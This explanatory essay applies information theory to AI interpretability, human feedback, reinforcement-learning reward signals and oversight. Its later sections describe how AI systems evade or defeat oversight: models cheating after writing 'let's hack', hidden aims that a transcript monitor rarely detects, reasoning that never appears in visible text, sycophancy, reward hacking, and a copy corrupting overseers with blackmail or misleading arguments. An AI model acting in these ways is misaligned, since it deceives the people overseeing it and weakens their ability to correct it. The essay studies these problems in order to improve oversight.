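Activations are the results of a network's computations. The parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how the network carries out those computations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a short description of the parameters that a network uses on each input. They split the parameters into components that add up to the original network, and they try to make each component as simple as possible and to need as few as possible for any one input. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing the component for that fact should make no difference on inputs about other things.

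Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced their way of estimating which components matter with one that partially removes components at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stronger version to a complete but small language model with 67 million parameters.

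Bushnaq and colleagues also show why brevity isn't enough. Someone could invent a separate component for every training example and choose its numbers so that it alone reproduces the network's output. Each example would then need only one component, the fewest possible, but the components would form a giant lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network. To rule this out, they require the output to stay the same when any combination of the components an example doesn't need is removed. The invented components would usually fail this test, because leaving in some of those made for other examples would disrupt the output.

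The new method trains against an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded components, and the result is only partly robust. The KL divergence between the original and altered models' outputs was 0.83 after about 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so some of these components still matter in combination. Complete robustness may not be the right goal, because it can rule out short descriptions that are accurate in almost every realistic case. The researchers also edited one component by hand and changed how the model predicted emoticons, as they had intended, which is better evidence that the components are real.

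It is also unclear which description should be short. Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of activations, and parameter decomposition shortens the description of the parameters in use. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, and Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure "merely a proxy" for that. They know of no general way to measure how simple a component's computation is. Their work supports using MDL to propose explanations, but they had to remove and edit parts of the network to test whether it works as those explanations imply.

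### What an observer can extract

To answer a narrower question, such as whether a model's activations show that it is reading a false statement, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts the answer from the activations. If the probe succeeds, that shows the activations contain the information, but not that the network did anything to make it accessible.

Mutual information can't show how readable a property is in a layer's activations. By the data-processing inequality, no layer contains more information about the property than the input does. Any invertible scrambling of a layer also preserves its mutual information with everything else, so encrypted activations would score as well as readable ones. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) lists this invariance as an advantage of information theory. It is a defect for probing, and the same defect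 lets a scrambled copy of a natural latent count as a translation.

A probe's accuracy isn't a reliable guide either, because a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov pointed out that probes can be about as accurate on random labels as on real grammatical ones. They proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, which again uses prequential coding, the sender transmits a first batch of labels, both sides train a probe on it, and the probe's predictions shorten the code for the next batch.

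Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and probes on two different layers both end up 95% accurate. The first probe reaches that level after 50 examples, and the second guesses at random until it has seen 800. The labels take about 322 bits to encode with the first layer and 857 with the second. Voita and Titov found that code length distinguished real labels from random ones in cases where accuracy did not.

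Yilun Xu and colleagues changed the definition of information itself in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They start by choosing a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, processing such as decryption can increase usable information.

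The answer depends on V. If a property is true exactly when two random bits differ, a linear probe that sees both bits can extract no usable information about it, while a small nonlinear network can extract one full bit. Researchers have to decide which observer they care about, and neither a linear probe nor a large network is an obvious stand-in for a person. Neither measure shows that the network being probed uses the information the probe can read.

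Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much an observer with limited computing time can learn from a dataset as a whole. Of all the programs P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is MDL's two-part code with a time limit. The length of the best program, |P|, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn. The second term is time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer.

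A pseudorandom generator shows the difference. If it stretches a 1,000-bit seed to a million bits, the output has at most 1,000 bits of Shannon entropy. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, to any observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has nearly maximum randomness and almost no structure. AlphaZero, the opposite case, learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training algorithm have a short description, so by the classical measures the finished network contains almost no information, which is hard to reconcile with how well it plays.

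Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training. The simplest estimate adds up, over the course of training, how far a network's loss exceeds its final value. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least logarithmically with the data's size, but they see much faster growth in some natural data. Epiplexity measures only how much structure there is. Two networks could learn equal amounts from the same data but organize it in ways that are not equally easy for people to follow.

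### The information bottleneck dispute

The boldest claim about compression in neural networks was that it explains why they work on new data at all. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, describes an ideal representation T of an input X for predicting a target Y. It minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

so it keeps as little as possible about the input while preserving what helps with the prediction, and β sets the balance between the two. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that networks approach this ideal in two phases. First they quickly gain information about the labels. Then, over a much longer period, random fluctuations in training make them lose information about the input. Tishby's theory held that this second phase is what makes networks generalize.

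Andrew Saxe and colleagues found in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) that none of this holds in general. Compression depended mainly on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies. It appeared with tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, but not with the more widely used ReLU, and networks that did not compress still generalized well. Compression also appeared when training had no random fluctuations. An updated version of the paper kept the idea that networks discard details irrelevant to the task, but found that they do so while fitting the data, not in a later phase.

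Both sides had a problem measuring mutual information. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that, with common activation functions such as tanh, the mutual information between input and activations is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If the inputs are a finite set, it is almost always a constant. With 1,024 equally likely images, for instance, each image produces its own pattern of activations, so the mutual information is 10 bits before, during and after training.

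The early experiments got changing values because they rounded activations into bins. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the binned estimates measure clustering. As training brings the activations for images of the same class closer together, more of them fall into the same bin. The clustering is real, but the network loses no information in Shannon's sense. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that compression may not cause generalization.

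In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem by training 375 small networks with layers whose units output only 0 or 1, which makes the mutual information finite. They focused on layers of at most about ten units, because wider layers have too many possible patterns to estimate from the available data. In most experiments the layers compressed, ending with at least 25% less information than at their peak.

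In Nothnagel and Geiger's experiments, compression did not reliably improve accuracy on new data. They made 19 comparisons between the information a layer kept and the network's accuracy. In 12, keeping more information went with higher accuracy, though two of these involved layers too wide for a reliable estimate. In four, keeping more information went with lower accuracy, and the other three showed no clear relationship. Their explanation is that a network can compress by discarding either irrelevant detail or information needed for the task, and the number of bits it keeps does not distinguish the two.

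## Oversight as a channel of limited capacity

People have to tell an AI system what they want and check what it does, and some researchers treat both tasks as communication over a narrow channel. An early example is iterated distillation and amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. In it, a human overseer splits a hard question into parts and delegates them to copies of an AI assistant. Training then produces a new assistant that imitates the overseer and copies working together, and the cycle repeats with this better assistant.

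### Short messages and safe inputs

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders noticed that Christiano's readers could have two different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as they can. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only short messages from a finite set and passes anything longer to other copies without looking at it. This restriction is for security, because a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might turn an overseer against the task, and one corrupted copy could then spread the attack to the others.

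If the set of inputs is small enough, people can search it for attacks in advance. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano estimates that one person writing a test query every 30 seconds could write about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people could write 2 million. He suspects that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times more often than random sampling, so he thinks a team could test whether 100 million random queries contain one. He would feel fairly safe with a set of 10⁸ possible queries and unsafe with 10³⁰. Those sets correspond to messages of about 27 and 100 bits. Saunders reckons that this is equivalent to phrases of two and seven words from a 10,000-word vocabulary. A billion computers that each checked a billion inputs a second would need about 32,000 years to search the larger set.

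A limit of b bits allows 2^b possible messages, so each extra bit doubles the number to check. This argument doesn't use Shannon's capacity, the rate at which messages can get through noise, because the overseer's channel has no noise and its average behavior hardly matters when a single rare input could do the damage. Christiano also sketches a measure of complexity closer to Shannon's theory, −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person picking a query at random would produce Q. This is the length of Q in a code that gives common queries short labels. If an overseer splits a query into 16 parts, each part is simpler than the original as long as that part leaves about 5 bits of uncertainty about the original. Christiano doubts that −log µ(Q) is the right definition of complexity and expects someone to find a better one.

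Saunders points out that if the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the human's answer to each one and replace the human with a lookup table. The proposal therefore works only if enough lookups in a fixed table add up to sophisticated reasoning. Some skills will be lost, and the computer engineer Wei Dai gave translation as an example. People translate a sentence by reading it as a whole and using knowledge they can't put into words, so copies of the human that each see a few words will do worse.

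Some researchers therefore expect a low-bandwidth system to be less competitive than AI trained without such restrictions. One reply, apparently Christiano's, is that the large group of humans doesn't have to be competitive because it never runs in full. Only a few members work at any time, and a trained network stands in for the rest, so an inefficient division of labor need not slow training. The reply appears in the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

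This addresses speed but not the missing skills. Christiano suggests that the system learn to safely use outside sources for those, such as human translators. He also tried a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows, making simpler and simpler claims until the judge has to look at only one pixel. He believes the honest debater can win quite easily. But the method needs differences that people can state, and one commenter objected that people can tell two similar faces apart in photographs without being able to say how.

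Yudkowsky's own objection would apply even if every message were safe. He argues that good people could operate the parts of a computer without understanding its program, and their goodness wouldn't affect what the program does. Christiano agrees that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, and hopes to increase capability without introducing harmful optimization at any step. A limit on message length can't settle whether the whole is safe, because it applies to each copy and not to what the group computes.

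### Feedback and the value of more data

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies Shannon's theorems directly to the human feedback used to train language models. Cao models feedback in two stages: a person's values shape an internal judgment, which the person then expresses as feedback, such as a rating. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback can't carry more information about the values than either stage transmits. Cao calls the smaller of these two amounts a capacity, C, although it depends on how the values are distributed, whereas Shannon's capacity is a maximum over all input distributions.

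To get a lower bound on error, Cao supposes that the person's values are one of M equally likely possibilities, each of which calls for a different action. If every action is simply right or wrong, Fano's inequality gives

P(error) ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With M = 1,024 and C = 1 bit, the bound is again 80%. The number of training examples, m, does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the bound. If the values were more complicated, with about a million possibilities, each piece of feedback would have to carry at least 17 bits to bring the error down to 10%.

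The inequality is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the setup. The system sees one piece of feedback about a target before it acts, and each training example has a new target independent of the others. Earlier labels therefore contain no information about the current target, though they can help the system learn how people express themselves.

A person's basic values presumably persist from one question to the next. Cao does not work out this case, but the same inequality covers it. If m answers all concern one fixed target, and the noise in each answer is independent, together they carry at most mC bits, so

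P(error) ≥ 1 − (mC + 1) / log₂ M

For M = 1,024 and C = 1 bit, this bound gives no information when m is 9 or more. The last column of the table shows the lowest error achievable with perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers.

| Answers (m) | Bound, new target each time | Bound, one fixed target | Lowest achievable error, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 98.4% |
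| 8 | 80% | 10% | 75% |
| 9 | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Ten questions are enough because each can halve the remaining possibilities. Noisy answers would require more questions, but the chance of error would still approach zero as more were asked, as long as no two possible targets produce the same pattern of answers.

Cao's pessimism is partly justified where that condition fails. If raters can't tell a correct proof from a persuasive wrong one, their ratings carry no information about the difference, however many there are. Cao suggests that a powerful optimizer starts fitting quirks of the feedback once it has used up the useful signal. This might explain sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the bound.

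Cao pairs the lower bound with an upper bound, from PAC-Bayes theory, on how much worse a trained system does on new data than on its training data. In terms of the capacity C, measured in nats, the upper bound includes a penalty of at least √(C/2), however many examples there are. Increasing the capacity therefore lowers the lower bound but raises the upper one. The penalty is 0.59 at 1 bit, and above about 2.9 bits it exceeds 1, the largest possible error, so the upper bound no longer guarantees anything.

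Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, derives a critical rate of communication from the distinctions that a more capable agent makes and a less capable one can't. In a small simulated environment where one agent distinguishes 781 classes of history and the other 289, this rate is about 1.4 bits per step. Nixon applies the result to human feedback only qualitatively, because nobody can yet count the distinctions that real people and AI systems make.

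Bits may not be the best unit for measuring oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead measures the gap in skill between an overseer and the system it oversees, using Elo ratings like those of chess players. In its numerical examples, chains of overseers succeed less than 52% of the time against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

### How many bits a reward carries

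In reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and receives rewards, the feedback can be extremely sparse. In a 2016 talk, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. The cake itself was learning to predict raw data, which provides millions of bits per example. The icing was supervised learning, and the cherry was reinforcement learning, which provides a few bits once in a while.

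The comparison returned in 2025 with language models. During pretraining, a model gets a signal from every token. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, it writes a whole solution and then gets a single number, often just pass or fail. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that these solutions often run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when the model passes half the time. At a 1% pass rate it carries 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always failure and therefore easy to predict.

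*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from AIGI, a governance research group at the University of Oxford, estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits of signal per token early on and about 3 by the end. At 3 bits per token, 100,000 tokens of text provide about 300,000 bits, while reinforcement learning gets at most one bit from a solution of the same length.

Some evidence suggests that the bit count matters in practice. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, tested LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. On mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards, even the smallest LoRA did as well as training all the parameters. The paper calculates that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest LoRA for a model with 8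 billion parameters adds about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. Small LoRAs can do worse than full training when a model learns from large sets of written examples, as expected if those examples contain more information.

Reinforcement learning may still change a model substantially, because N bits of reward can select among up to 2^N results of training, an enormous number for 320,000 bits. The count also ignores how relevant the bits are. The reward concerns what the trainers care about, while many of the 3 bits per token concern matters such as the choice between two synonyms, and some reflect chance that no model could learn to predict.

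Each bit of feedback improves a model more when the model already has relevant knowledge from pretraining. If it already has 16 ways of approaching a problem, 4 bits are enough to pick the best, which may improve its performance dramatically. But if the model never succeeds, every attempt gets the same reward, so the reward carries zero bits.

Trainers can also collect richer feedback. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives up to 4 bits, and a written correction can give hundreds. AlphaZero learned from who won each game and from the move probabilities that its own search produced.

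### The length of human values

Whether people can supply enough bits depends on how many it takes to describe what they value. Yudkowsky has long argued that it takes many, because evolution gave people many separate desires that no short program can summarize, which means that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. He also argues that leaving out even one of them could ruin the result. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a future that preserves everything people value except their dislike of boredom, and so repeats a single best experience over and over. If both claims hold, designers have to specify a great deal and get nearly all of it right.

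The usual reply is that designers need to supply only the information that the model doesn't already have. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, so the remaining description could be short, just as a call number is enough to find a long book in a library. If a model had a billion candidate concepts and human values were one of them, 30 bits would be enough to identify the right one. This assumes that the model has the right concept in a form that people can identify, and whether humans and AI systems share concepts in this way is unsettled.

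Even if an AI system represents human values accurately, it could pursue something else. Yudkowsky compares training with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes. People now understand this and use contraception anyway. If two systems would give the same answers to every question that people ask, the answers carry zero bits about which one training has produced, even if the difference between the systems can be described briefly.

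In the discussion of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a commenter who appears to be Christiano replies that evolution did not try to solve this problem. He says developers can train on situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behavior. They may also be able to aim for something simpler than human values, an assistant that accepts correction, which he compares to breeding an animal for docility. Yudkowsky agrees that such deference probably has a shorter description than all of human values, but he expects it to be very hard to learn from human-labeled examples because he thinks it runs against the way effective reasoning naturally develops. A short description can be hard to find, and Kolmogorov complexity does not measure that difficulty.

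### Control measured in bits

Increasing a person's empowerment is a way to help them without describing their values. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its future states. When outcomes are deterministic, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so someone who can reach any of 8 rooms has 3 bits. Later researchers gave AI assistants the goal of increasing a person's empowerment. The main objection is that capacity counts all distinguishable states equally. Unlocking 8 cupboards would raise the person's empowerment to 4 bits, even if the kitchen is the only place they want to reach.

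Optimization power, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, measures how strongly a system steers the world towards what it prefers. It is minus log₂ of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved. If that fraction is 1/1,024, the system scores 10 bits. The score is the length of a code word rather than the capacity of a channel. The main objection to the measure is that it depends on how one counts outcomes. A robot that puts a ball into the best of 16 boxes scores 4 bits if each box is an outcome, but only 1 bit if the outcomes are "best box" and "some other box", weighted equally.

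### What a monitor can see

Overseers also need information from the AI system, and many monitors look for it in the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. *Sam Marks's Shortform* describes this text as a special output channel because the model's usual persona often doesn't seem able to control it intentionally. Models have written things like "let's hack" there before cheating on a task.

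By the data-processing inequality, a monitor that sees only the visible record can learn no more about a model's aims than the record contains, because the aims affect the monitor's verdict only through the record. Suppose half of a group of models have a hidden aim and mention it in 10% of their transcripts, which are otherwise indistinguishable from the other models' transcripts. A transcript then carries about 0.05 bits about whether its model has a hidden aim, and the best possible monitor is wrong 45% of the time. A more intelligent monitor would do no better with the same transcripts, and longer transcripts would help only if the extra text depended on the aim.

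The UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Overseers can get around the limit with other sources of information, such as tests in new situations or the model's activations. Christiano hopes to give a smarter overseer insight into a weaker agent's thinking, perhaps by having the agent share weights with a system that generates explanations. The activations contain at least as much information as the text they produce, but how much of it the overseer can use depends on what the overseer can compute.
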